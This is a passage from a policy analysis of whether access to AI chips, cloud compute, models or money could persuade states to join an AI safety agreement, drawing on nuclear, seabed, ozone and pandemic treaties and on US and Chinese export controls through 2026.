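The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is the model for several AI proposals, including Belfield's. Most of its members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 may keep theirs but must negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Article IV confirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy. It also commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for that purpose, but does not guarantee anyone a particular reactor or sum of money.

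Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. All four have nuclear weapons, so the treaty failed to attract or keep some of the states whose restraint mattered most.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's large membership doesn't prove that states accepted restraint in exchange for technology. An essay published by H-Diplo/ISSF (2015), a forum for historians of diplomacy and security, disputes the familiar account that other states gave up the bomb in return for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. It stresses that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan, for instance, risked losing American military protection, which probably mattered more to them than Article IV.

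Suppliers also allowed nuclear sales to India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules, and in 1992 the group stopped most nuclear sales to countries that did not accept inspections of all their nuclear sites. In 2008 the group exempted India from this rule at the urging of the United States, which wanted closer relations with India.

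#### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

Civilian nuclear programmes train physicists and produce plutonium, so the reward in this bargain could help a state break its promise. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested this using more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced a military threat. The link held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists, and Fuhrmann concludes that no nuclear assistance is proliferation-proof.

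Brown and Kaplow (2014) found something similar for the IAEA, which both promotes nuclear technology and inspects it. States that received its technical help with the fuel cycle, meaning the production, use and reprocessing of reactor fuel, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. This result does not cover the IAEA's projects in medicine and farming.

These are correlations, and a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that power stations, at least, add little to the risk of proliferation. He compared countries with and without nuclear energy programmes in each year from 1954 to 2000. He also compared how many of the countries in each group that sought weapons, up to the present, eventually got them.

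| Outcome | No energy programme | Energy programme |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting to seek weapons, counting only working reactors | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| The same, also counting reactors under construction | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| Weapons seekers that succeeded | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |

The middle row seems to support Fuhrmann, but the 0.51 percent is only about four weapons programmes. Countries that can afford reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial. When Miller allowed for this, an energy programme raised the odds of seeking weapons by 40 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Basic industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Miller admits that any effect is hard to detect with so few cases, so his data are evidence against a large danger but don't rule out a moderate one.

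The two studies also measure different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements of every kind, while Miller counted reactors that countries were building or running. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Both studies could be right if scientific training and research reactors spread useful skills, while large power programmes bring restraints that offset the skills they add.

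Miller describes two such restraints. A nuclear power programme attracts inspectors and foreign spies, which makes a secret weapons project harder to hide. It also gives a country something to lose, because a government that broke its promise could soon have trouble keeping its power stations running. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power stations, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

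Reviewers of Miller's later book on American policy generally agreed, in an H-Diplo/ISSF discussion, that the threat of sanctions had been effective. One of them, Fuhrmann, thought the book implied that the world would otherwise have more nuclear powers. Sanctions are easy to underrate because leaders who expect them may never start a weapons programme.

Hymans (2011) goes further than Miller and argues that civilian cooperation often slows a developing country's progress towards a bomb. His main case is Yugoslavia, where foreign contacts gave nuclear scientists more independence from the government and made it easier for them to leave for jobs abroad. A country that receives training can therefore lose the people who were trained, but the same would not apply to equipment. One country's experience is also weak evidence for a general rule.

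Suppliers have long considered equipment for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel the most dangerous kind of help because it makes the material for bombs. In the 1970s, according to Miller, the US government fully or partly succeeded in blocking such exports to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or in attaching stricter safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives members grounds to seek this equipment because it guarantees their right to peaceful nuclear technology. Iran used that argument to defend its enrichment programme until Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. Harvard's Belfer Center still calls the earlier decades of efforts to stop nuclear weapons spreading "mostly successful".

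#### Two reactors for North Korea

In 1994 the US government made a much more specific bargain with North Korea, the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme. In return, an international consortium led by the United States would build two power reactors there, of a type less suited to making bombs, and supply heavy fuel oil until they were ready.

The freeze held for about eight years. The consortium didn't begin major construction of the first reactor until 2002. By then, the US government had evidence that North Korea was trying to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. The consortium halted work in 2003, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

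The National Interest's *America's Nuclear Export Controls Are Fundamentally Flawed* calls the offer a "$5 billion nuclear bribe" and raises the concern that no one could have stopped North Korea from using the plutonium if the reactors had been finished. That concern is fair, but North Korea produced no new plutonium for eight years, which was a real gain, and the slow schedule meant that it never received the reactors. The bargain failed partly because it restrained one route to a bomb and left another for later. A chip deal that limited training in registered data centres would have the same gap if a state could train models elsewhere.

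### Seabed mining

Nuclear exporters mostly sold their technology at a profit, whereas the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea required mining companies to share theirs with a future competitor.

In the 1970s, companies hoped to collect lumps of nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese from the deep ocean floor, which belongs to no country. Developing countries wanted a share. Naval powers wanted free passage through straits, and coastal states wanted control over fish and oil up to 200 nautical miles from shore. Governments negotiated all of this as one package from 1973 to 1982 and allowed no state to opt out of the parts it disliked.

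Under the convention, a company could mine the international seabed only with permission from a new International Seabed Authority. The company had to propose two sites of equal estimated value. The Authority would give it one and reserve the other for developing countries or for the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company. The miner would pay $500,000 to apply and at least $1 million a year. Once production began, it could choose to pay 5 percent of the metals' value, rising to 12 percent after ten years. If the Enterprise could not buy suitable equipment on the open market, the miner had to sell it the technology on "fair and reasonable" commercial terms.

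In April 1982, 130 states voted for the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and 17 abstained. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against it. President Reagan objected to the seabed mining terms, including compulsory technology transfer, limits on production, and a decision-making system in which the United States had no guaranteed seat. Britain and West Germany also refused to sign, and several other industrial countries signed but did not ratify. When the convention received its sixtieth ratification in 1993, enough to bring it into force a year later, nearly all the members were developing countries. The treaty promised them technology and revenue, but the countries expected to provide these had not joined.

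The US government had little reason to accept the mining terms in exchange for the convention's benefits, because the convention's supporters could not withhold those benefits. In 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would follow the convention's rules on navigation and claimed a 200-mile economic zone of its own. Other states largely respected both because they regarded these rules as customary law that applied to everyone.

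In July 1994, a few months before the convention took effect, governments rewrote the mining terms. They dropped the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits and member states' duty to finance the Enterprise. They replaced the fixed charges with a general rule that payments should be fair and comparable to those for mining on land. They also guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. Germany, Japan, France and Britain became members within three years, and the convention now has about 170 parties.

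The revision also came when metal prices had fallen and large-scale seabed mining looked decades away, so developing countries gave up income they could not expect soon. Negotiators should not assume that recipients would give up chips or money as easily if both were already available.

Sharing mining technology did not make mining more dangerous, but the requirement to share it weakened restraint indirectly by keeping out the countries whose companies were most able to mine. The United States and several others issued licences under their own laws instead. The US government signed the 1994 revision, but the Senate has never approved the Law of the Sea convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters. If the terms of sharing keep the most capable state out of an agreement, that state may still not consider itself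 bound decades later.

### Ozone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Unlike the seabed terms, this bargain attracted both the states that had to pay and the states that received money.

At first, the Montreal Protocol relied mainly on a penalty for staying out. Members agreed to stop importing CFCs from nonmembers. Later, they would also stop exporting CFCs to nonmembers and buying products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply. China and India, which expected to make many more refrigerators, still refused to join unless richer countries helped them pay for substitutes. They argued that richer countries had caused nearly all the damage to the ozone layer.

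In 1990 members of the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund. They set its first three-year budget at $160 million and agreed to add up to $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund pays only the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory would cost $10 million with CFCs and $11 million with a safer chemical, the fund can cover the $1 million difference. Seven richer and seven developing countries run the fund, and when they vote, a decision needs a majority in each group.

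The protocol also lets a developing country notify the other members if it cannot comply because it has not received enough help. The members then decide what to do, and cannot start proceedings against the country in the meantime. This resembles Category C of the customs agreement, but the protocol also has a fund whose budget donors agree on in advance.

Every country has now joined the Montreal Protocol, and members have cut their use of the chemicals it originally covered by about 99 percent. It is unclear how much of this is due to the grants and how much to the trade restrictions, since both applied to China and India when they joined. South Korea joined in 1992 partly because the restrictions threatened its exports.

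The restraint also cost rich countries little compared with what they gained. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that limiting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion by 2075. It put the benefits, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, at more than $1 trillion even if the United States acted alone. DuPont, the largest producer, also expected to sell substitutes. The United States would probably have acted without any bargain, as some member of a "privileged group" does in Olson's theory. The fund was needed to extend the restraint to developing countries before their production grew.

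Even so, the first Bush administration opposed the fund in early 1990, partly because it feared setting a precedent for climate change. It gave in that June, after pressure from allies and American industry. Members adopted text stating that the fund does not prejudge later arrangements on other environmental problems.

The grants mostly strengthened the restraint because they paid for replacements for the banned chemicals, but they did not remove the temptation to cheat. After 2012, emissions of one CFC rose unexpectedly, and atmospheric scientists traced at least 40 percent of the increase to eastern China, whose government had received money to end production. The emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. Air measurements had revealed the problem, but no comparable instrument lets one country detect a secret training run in another.

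### Pandemics

When a new virus appears, laboratories in richer countries often need samples and genetic sequences from poorer ones to develop tests and vaccines. The country with the outbreak provides these but may be among the last to receive the vaccines. The World Health Organization (WHO) has been trying to make this exchange fair for almost 20 years.

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu after learning that an Australian company had used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesia might not be able to afford. In 2011 WHO members adopted a framework for sharing influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic. Manufacturers that use WHO's network of flu laboratories help pay for it, and those that receive virus samples sign contracts promising a share of their vaccines, drugs or other help in a pandemic. The deal covered one type of virus, and companies knew what they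 were getting. There has been no flu pandemic since, so it is unclear whether they would deliver the vaccines while their own governments were demanding them.

The broader WHO Pandemic Agreement covers prevention, health workers, research and supply chains as well as sharing. The World Health Assembly, where every WHO member has a vote, adopted it on 20 May 2025. In the committee vote the day before, no member opposed it, 11 abstained, and the United States, which was leaving the WHO, did not take part.

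Countries were able to adopt the WHO Pandemic Agreement because negotiators left the hardest part, pathogen access and benefit sharing, for an annex. Under the main text, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20 percent of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of it as donations. In the annex, negotiators must settle who counts as a participant, what contracts participants sign, and which laboratories and databases belong to the system. Many developing countries want binding obligations on anyone who uses the pathogen material, while many countries with large drug industries worry that complicated conditions would slow research.

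Members were supposed to finish the annex by May 2026 but did not. In July they agreed that they needed more talks. A September round also ended without consensus, even on details such as the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush because so much was at stake. It was written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports developing countries' demands. *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (Health Policy Watch, 2026) reports that one of the agreement's architects worried instead about losing momentum.

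In November Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat who had helped lead the original negotiations, joined the leadership of the annex talks (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). After two more weeks of meetings, Brazil's ambassador described considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Members now aim to submit the annex to the Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

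The missing annex has delayed the whole agreement by at least a year. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Until then, the agreement creates no legal duty to improve disease surveillance or protect health workers, although neither task depends on how manufacturers divide their vaccines.

Amendments to a separate set of rules, the International Health Regulations, moved faster. The regulations govern how countries report and respond to outbreaks. WHO members adopted the amendments in June 2024, and they took effect in September 2025, creating a new level of alert called the pandemic emergency. They moved faster partly because amendments to these regulations bind every member that does not reject them in time, without ratification, and partly because members did not make them wait for an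 agreement on vaccines.

Developing countries had a reason to accept the delay, since it gives them the leverage that Sierra Leone would lack in an AI deal that settled safety first. But the delay also leaves everyone, including people in developing countries, less protected if a pandemic starts before the annex is agreed.

### Why some of these bargains held

The table compares the four bargains by the benefit each offered.

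| Bargain | Could others withhold the benefit? | Did the benefit weaken the restraint? | Did those who had to pay accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear treaty | Fuel and new reactors, yes; knowledge already shared, no | Possibly, most clearly with fuel-cycle technology | Yes, and suppliers usually earned money |
| 1982 seabed terms | Mining revenue, yes; navigation rights, no | No, but the terms kept major states out | No, until governments rewrote the terms |
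| Ozone protocol | Grants and trade in CFCs, yes | Rarely, because grants paid for substitutes | Yes, after American resistance |
| Pandemic agreement | Vaccines, yes; published gene sequences, no | No, but the dispute has delayed other duties | Not yet |

Four cases are too few to separate these causes. The ozone protocol also had an easier problem than the others, because companies could make affordable substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. Frontier AI has no obvious equivalent, since less dangerous models are often less useful.

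The cases suggest that the purpose of the money or technology matters. Ozone grants replaced the dangerous equipment, while a nuclear reactor could help a country build the weapon it had given up. Chips are more like the reactor, because a country could use them to develop the AI it had agreed not to build. An AI fund could follow the ozone grants more closely by paying to move a university's chips into a monitored data centre.

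Exclusion also depends on whether suppliers want to enforce it. Nuclear exporters could have kept refusing to trade with India but chose not to, so states that had given up weapons to qualify for the same trade had reason to feel cheated. The ozone protocol's trade restrictions were easier to maintain because they covered a few chemicals that members were already abandoning, and because almost every country soon joined, leaving few to ask for an exception.

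The countries that paid into the ozone fund accepted it when its budget was fixed for three years and they held half the seats on its committee. The seabed terms lasted indefinitely and did not guarantee the United States a role in applying them. Commercially, a supplier would find chip exports easier to accept than either arrangement, because the buyer pays, as with nuclear fuel. But the United States stayed out of the seabed convention partly because its terms would have made American companies equip a competitor, and a combined AI deal that included China would meet the same objection in Washington.

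## Whether compute access can be withheld, kept safe and reliably promised

Access to chips can keep a state in a safety agreement only if the state could not get enough chips elsewhere after breaking it. Suppliers must also expect the chips to add less danger than the agreement removes, and the state must believe that deliveries will continue as long as it complies. In late 2026, suppliers can still prevent a state from getting large numbers of the best chips, but a government that relied on an American promise to deliver them would be taking a serious risk.

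### Who else could supply the chips

China is the only country likely to offer a substitute for American chip designs in the next few years, and it makes far fewer chips. One of its largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, holds Huawei chips with the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates such figures from satellite images, company statements and cooling equipment. Its *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) puts the site at about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

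Memory is a large part of the problem. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to feed data to the processor quickly, and Chinese factories make little of it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. The gap should narrow to 11 times by 2028, but Nvidia will by then get about nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from nearly three times now. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home in 2028, its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's, which implies about 1 percent without the smuggling.

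But Huawei's chips are good enough to run models. On 1 December 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek said the code already handles large-scale traffic from real users. With very long prompts, half of the answers began within 0.28 seconds, according to *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技).

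DeepSeek's statement is about running models on Chinese chips, which is easier than training them on those chips. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them. Otherwise, they can use Chinese chips at a higher cost. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028, partly because it cannot buy the compute it needs.

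A threat to withhold chips therefore works better against some states than others. A Kenyan ministry that wants to run an existing model could manage with a few hundred of Huawei's Ascend chips, and China's government might supply them to win a partner. A country that wants several hundred thousand chips can only get them from American suppliers. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output, and that China's shortage will get worse. Every large shipment abroad would take chips from Chinese companies that want them.

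### Chips rented across a border

Withholding can also fail when the wrong users get access to American chips. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import the best Nvidia chips could rent them over the internet from a data centre in another country. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling this kind of access. A wider scandal over Nvidia's ties to China led its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign, according to *U.S. Closes Loophole on Chinese Access to Advanced AI Chips* (Newsroom America, 2026).

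The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that also introduced licences for Singapore and four other countries. Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million points on the agency's scale of processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres sharing work through a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's job between two buildings.

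A safety agreement that punished states by cutting off their chips would need similar rules. Otherwise, if suppliers cut off Malaysia for ignoring its commitments, Malaysian developers could rent the same chips in Thailand. Someone would also have to keep records of who uses each large data centre. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a scheme for identifying customers, both to know how China uses compute and to enforce the policies it already has.

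### Whether markets would spread the benefits anyway

Even if suppliers can withhold compute access, that access may not stay valuable for long. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost per question of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

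The redundancy objection to benefit sharing is that markets will soon provide what the deal offers, so states have little reason to give anything up for it. Suppose suppliers offered Kenya free use of a model that would cost $10 million a year at today's prices, in return for a safety law with foreign inspectors. If prices fell at Epoch's rate, the same use would cost about $770,000 after one year and $59,000 after two. Kenya could wait and pay for it then, without accepting inspectors.

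The size of the effect depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research which found that the cost of solving problems fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics test and 3.23 a year on another. At the slower rate, the $10 million offer would still be worth nearly $1 million after two years.

Open models strengthen the objection. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. A state that lost access to a model as a penalty might therefore have to wait only a year for an equivalent that nobody could take away.

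But the objection applies to a fixed level of ability, and many buyers want ability that keeps improving. A Singaporean company that rents out computing power needs each new generation of chips, because its customers will leave if it offers only last year's. Prices have not made such access plentiful. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

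Markets also serve only customers who can pay and connect, and only when governments allow it. Cheap models do little for a clinic without electricity, but a development fund could provide the power. When the US government restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, falling prices did not help users abroad. No seller can guarantee continued access by itself, so an assurance of it could be worth more to an adopter state than a discount, but only if the state believes it.

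### How much danger each benefit adds

Selling chips spreads dangerous abilities the most, because the buyer can train a model without safeguards and keep both the chips and the model if deliveries stop. Nuclear equipment poses a similar risk, since it could help a state make the weapon it had renounced. The risk from chips grows with the size of the order. A hundred chips could run a health ministry's chatbot but could not train a frontier model in any reasonable time. CFR calculates that three million H200s would have given China more computing power than it could produce domestically before 2028 or 2029.

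American law still applies to a chip after it is sold. Under the November rule, a data centre that starts serving Chinese companies above the limit needs a licence, even if it bought its chips years earlier and none of them has moved. This gives the US government grounds to punish the owner, for example by refusing further exports, but does not let officials switch the chips off.

Rented cloud capacity is easier to control. The provider can see how much a customer uses, and thousands of chips working together for weeks suggest a large training run. The provider can stop the run at once, but it cannot recover a model that the customer has already trained and copied, so it has to notice the problem early. Control also depends heavily on who the provider is. An American cloud company would probably obey an order from Washington to cut off a customer, but a company in the customer's own country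 might warn the customer first.

A customer who uses a finished model online never holds the chips or the weights, and the provider can filter dangerous requests. The customer can still copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Newsroom America cites a Reuters report that Chinese developers are increasingly using distillation to get around the chip controls. Criminals could also misuse a permitted account.

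The US government has begun to decide who gets early access to frontier models. Executive Order 14409 provides for "trusted partners" with such access, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. One of the fellows' projects is a proposal to publish the criteria for choosing these partners. Published criteria would also matter in a bargain between governments, since a state can't earn early access if it doesn't know what would qualify it.

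Money by itself gives a recipient no dangerous capability, but a finance ministry could spend a general grant on chips. Donors can reduce this risk by paying for specific things, as the ozone fund did. They can also stop a grant more easily than they can recover a data centre. However, money may not get the recipient what it wants, because a government that can afford chips may still be unable to get an export licence for them.

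### The AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (BIS, 2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule. It is the closest thing yet to a worldwide system of conditional access. The rule regulated who could import advanced chips, how many, where the chips could go and how securely their owners had to keep them (Harithas, 2025, *The AI Diffusion Framework*).

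The rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China and other embargoed countries could buy practically none. Every other country, including Singapore, India and the United Arab Emirates, faced a limit of about 50,000 advanced chips over three years. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips did not count towards the limit.

A country in the middle group could get more chips in two ways. Its own companies could get approval for particular data centres by meeting American standards for cybersecurity, physical protection and staff vetting. According to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an approved company from this group could buy the equivalent of 320,000 chips over two years, more than six times the ordinary limit for its whole country. Companies based in the allied group could get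 approval to place up to 7 percent of their worldwide AI capacity in any one country outside that group.

The other way was for governments to sign an arrangement aligning their policies on export controls, technology security and clean energy with those of the United States. The White House announced that a country that did so could double its national limit. This was an offer of compute in return for government commitments, although those commitments did not cover testing frontier models.

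BIS did justify the rule partly by the danger of the models themselves. It warned that advanced AI could help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons, and it put export controls on the weights of the most capable closed models. But the rule's conditions were about protecting chips and weights from theft and keeping them from China. A customer could have trained a model that nobody tested at an approved data centre in India, and the data centre could still have met every condition.

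Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry and from American partners, many of whom resented being in the middle group. BIS did not formally remove the rule until November 2026, and Morrison Foerster notes that in the meantime companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

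If Malaysia had spent those four months drafting stricter export controls to double its limit, it would have lost no chips, but its work would have gone unrewarded. The limit would have disappeared in May, leaving Malaysia free to buy as many chips as a neighbour that had done nothing. In November 2026 its companies would have needed licences again, even with the new controls. The data-centre approvals also ended, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), so a Malaysian operator could no longer qualify that way by keeping its chips secure.

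### What American access depends on now

The rules and agreements that followed attach several kinds of conditions to chips, mainly to do with security, investment and China.

Investment and political alignment were prominent in the Gulf's deals for American chips. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised to finance American data centres at least as large as those it built at home, and to bring its national security rules closer to American ones. That November the US Commerce Department let two Gulf companies, G42 and Humain, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements. The licence-free access that the Emirates won in July 2026 was based on investment, trade and help against Iran.

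The conditions for China mostly protect American supply. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, allows officials to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips case by case. The exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders, and may ship at most half as many of these chips to China as it ships within the United States. The Chinese buyer must check its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. An independent American laboratory must test the performance of samples from every shipment, but it does not check the models that Chinese companies later train on the chips.

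The November 2026 rule is mainly about geopolitical alignment against China. John Moolenaar, who chairs Congress's Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed it by saying that the best American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). BIS again mentions weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks among its reasons, but whether a customer needs a licence depends on where its parent company has its headquarters. A Chinese developer that tested its models thoroughly would face the restriction, while an American company in Singapore that tested nothing would be exempt as long as its supplier filed reports.

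None of these arrangements makes access to chips conditional on testing models, reporting accidents or pausing a dangerous training run. Negotiators could still reuse their checks on customers, protection against theft and reports on large data centres in a safety agreement. BIS also warns that it may punish countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. The US government is therefore already prepared to judge how well other governments police their data centres, and it would have to apply the same pressure to enforce safety commitments.

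The harder problem is that American officials can change the terms quickly. The export control law lets BIS issue these rules without seeking public comment first. The November rule took effect three days after officials filed it for public inspection, although some shipments already in transit had 30 days to arrive. A company that had spent two years building a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, would have had almost no time to respond.

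### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's government proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

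According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026), companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, though the final list has not yet taken effect.

Under the draft, a Kenyan hospital could keep using a Chinese model online and keep any open model it had downloaded. If it wanted a Chinese company to install a restricted model on the hospital's computers, the company might need permission from Beijing. Adopter states that turned to China to avoid American conditions could then depend on Chinese officials for some of their access.

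The controls could also help a safety agreement. If the United States and China agreed to cut off a state that broke its commitments, China would have a legal means of withholding its most advanced models, and the state could not simply switch suppliers. But either government could instead use its controls to reward friendly states, which would give a state in trouble with one reason to approach the other. The draft may also change before it becomes final, and preventing misuse is only one of its aims.

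### Four benefits compared

Benefits that suppliers can easily withdraw are risky to rely on, as development-first critics warn. Delivered chips are hard to take back, which reassures the recipient but worries the supplier.

A treaty could list the grounds for withdrawal, allow appeals, and set different rules for different uses. For example, it might let suppliers stop a suspicious training run immediately but require six months' notice before they cut off hospitals and schools. Donors could fix a fund's budget for several years, as they did for the ozone fund. In the United States, a law passed by Congress would be harder to reverse than a BIS rule, though also harder to obtain. Without such protections, a cautious adopter government would value promised chips at much less than their market price, so it would concede less in return.

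| Benefit | Can suppliers withhold it? | Does it weaken the safety goal? | Will recipients believe the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes for large orders of the best chips, less so for small orders | Most of the four, since buyers can train models and keep the chips | Yes once the chips arrive, but American terms for later deliveries change often |
| Rented cloud capacity | Yes, if providers know who their customers are | Somewhat, since providers can stop a training run but cannot recover a finished model | Doubtful, because access can end overnight |
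| Online access to models | Yes for the newest models, but cheap or open equivalents may follow within about a year | Less than chips if filters work, though distillation and misuse remain | Doubtful after the restrictions of June 2026 |
| Money | Yes, until donors pay it | Least, if it pays for specific safe uses | Mainly if donors pay in advance |

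## Which governments and companies a combined deal would move

Compute can influence only the governments that want it, and it is a difficult incentive to use with the United States and China, the two whose restraint matters most. The United States designs the best AI chips, so no other country can offer it better ones. China would like some of those chips, but American export controls exist largely to keep China from getting them. Most other states that want compute don't train frontier models, so a deal that exchanged chips for safety rules would mostly bring promises from states that create little of the danger.

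### What an adopter's promise is worth

Such a promise has value if developers might otherwise move to that state to escape the rules, and its value depends on how many chips the state hosts. Suppose each Nvidia H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, less than the largest models of 2025 needed, would take about a month in a data centre with 100,000 H100s. It would take eight years in a Kenyan data centre with 1,000. An agreement that covered only frontier models would therefore have to include the United Arab Emirates but could safely leave out Kenya.

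An agreement with a lower compute limit needs more members, because smaller sites can exceed it. The same Kenyan data centre could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about a month. Small sites will also matter more as training methods come to need less compute.

Offering a country chips in return for a promise to follow safety rules partly creates the risk that the promise is meant to reduce. If Kenya has no large data centre, nobody can hide a large training run there, and its absence from the agreement does little harm. If it received 100,000 chips for signing, someone could hide one there. Bundling makes more sense for states that already host many chips or would get them anyway.

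Adopter states can also provide information. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) cites a warning to G20 finance ministers from Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England. He said one exploited weakness could spread quickly because so many financial institutions rely on the same few AI models and cloud providers. A bank in Nairobi might notice such a weakness before anyone in California. Kenya would also want to hear other countries' warnings, so it would probably need help with reporting more than a reward for it.

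A government's position also depends on what it could get without the deal and on who at home could stop it.

| Party | Best alternative to a combined deal | Who must approve or pay |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Separate deals that exchange chips for investment and political support | The president for export rules, Congress for money, two-thirds of the Senate for a treaty |
| China | Its own chips and its own partnerships with adopter states | The Communist Party leadership, then the legislature's standing committee |
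| Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands | The access to American chips they already have | National parliaments, under pressure from chip companies that sell to China |
| European Union and Britain | Their own safety rules and existing access | EU governments and usually the European Parliament; in Britain, Parliament can delay ratification |
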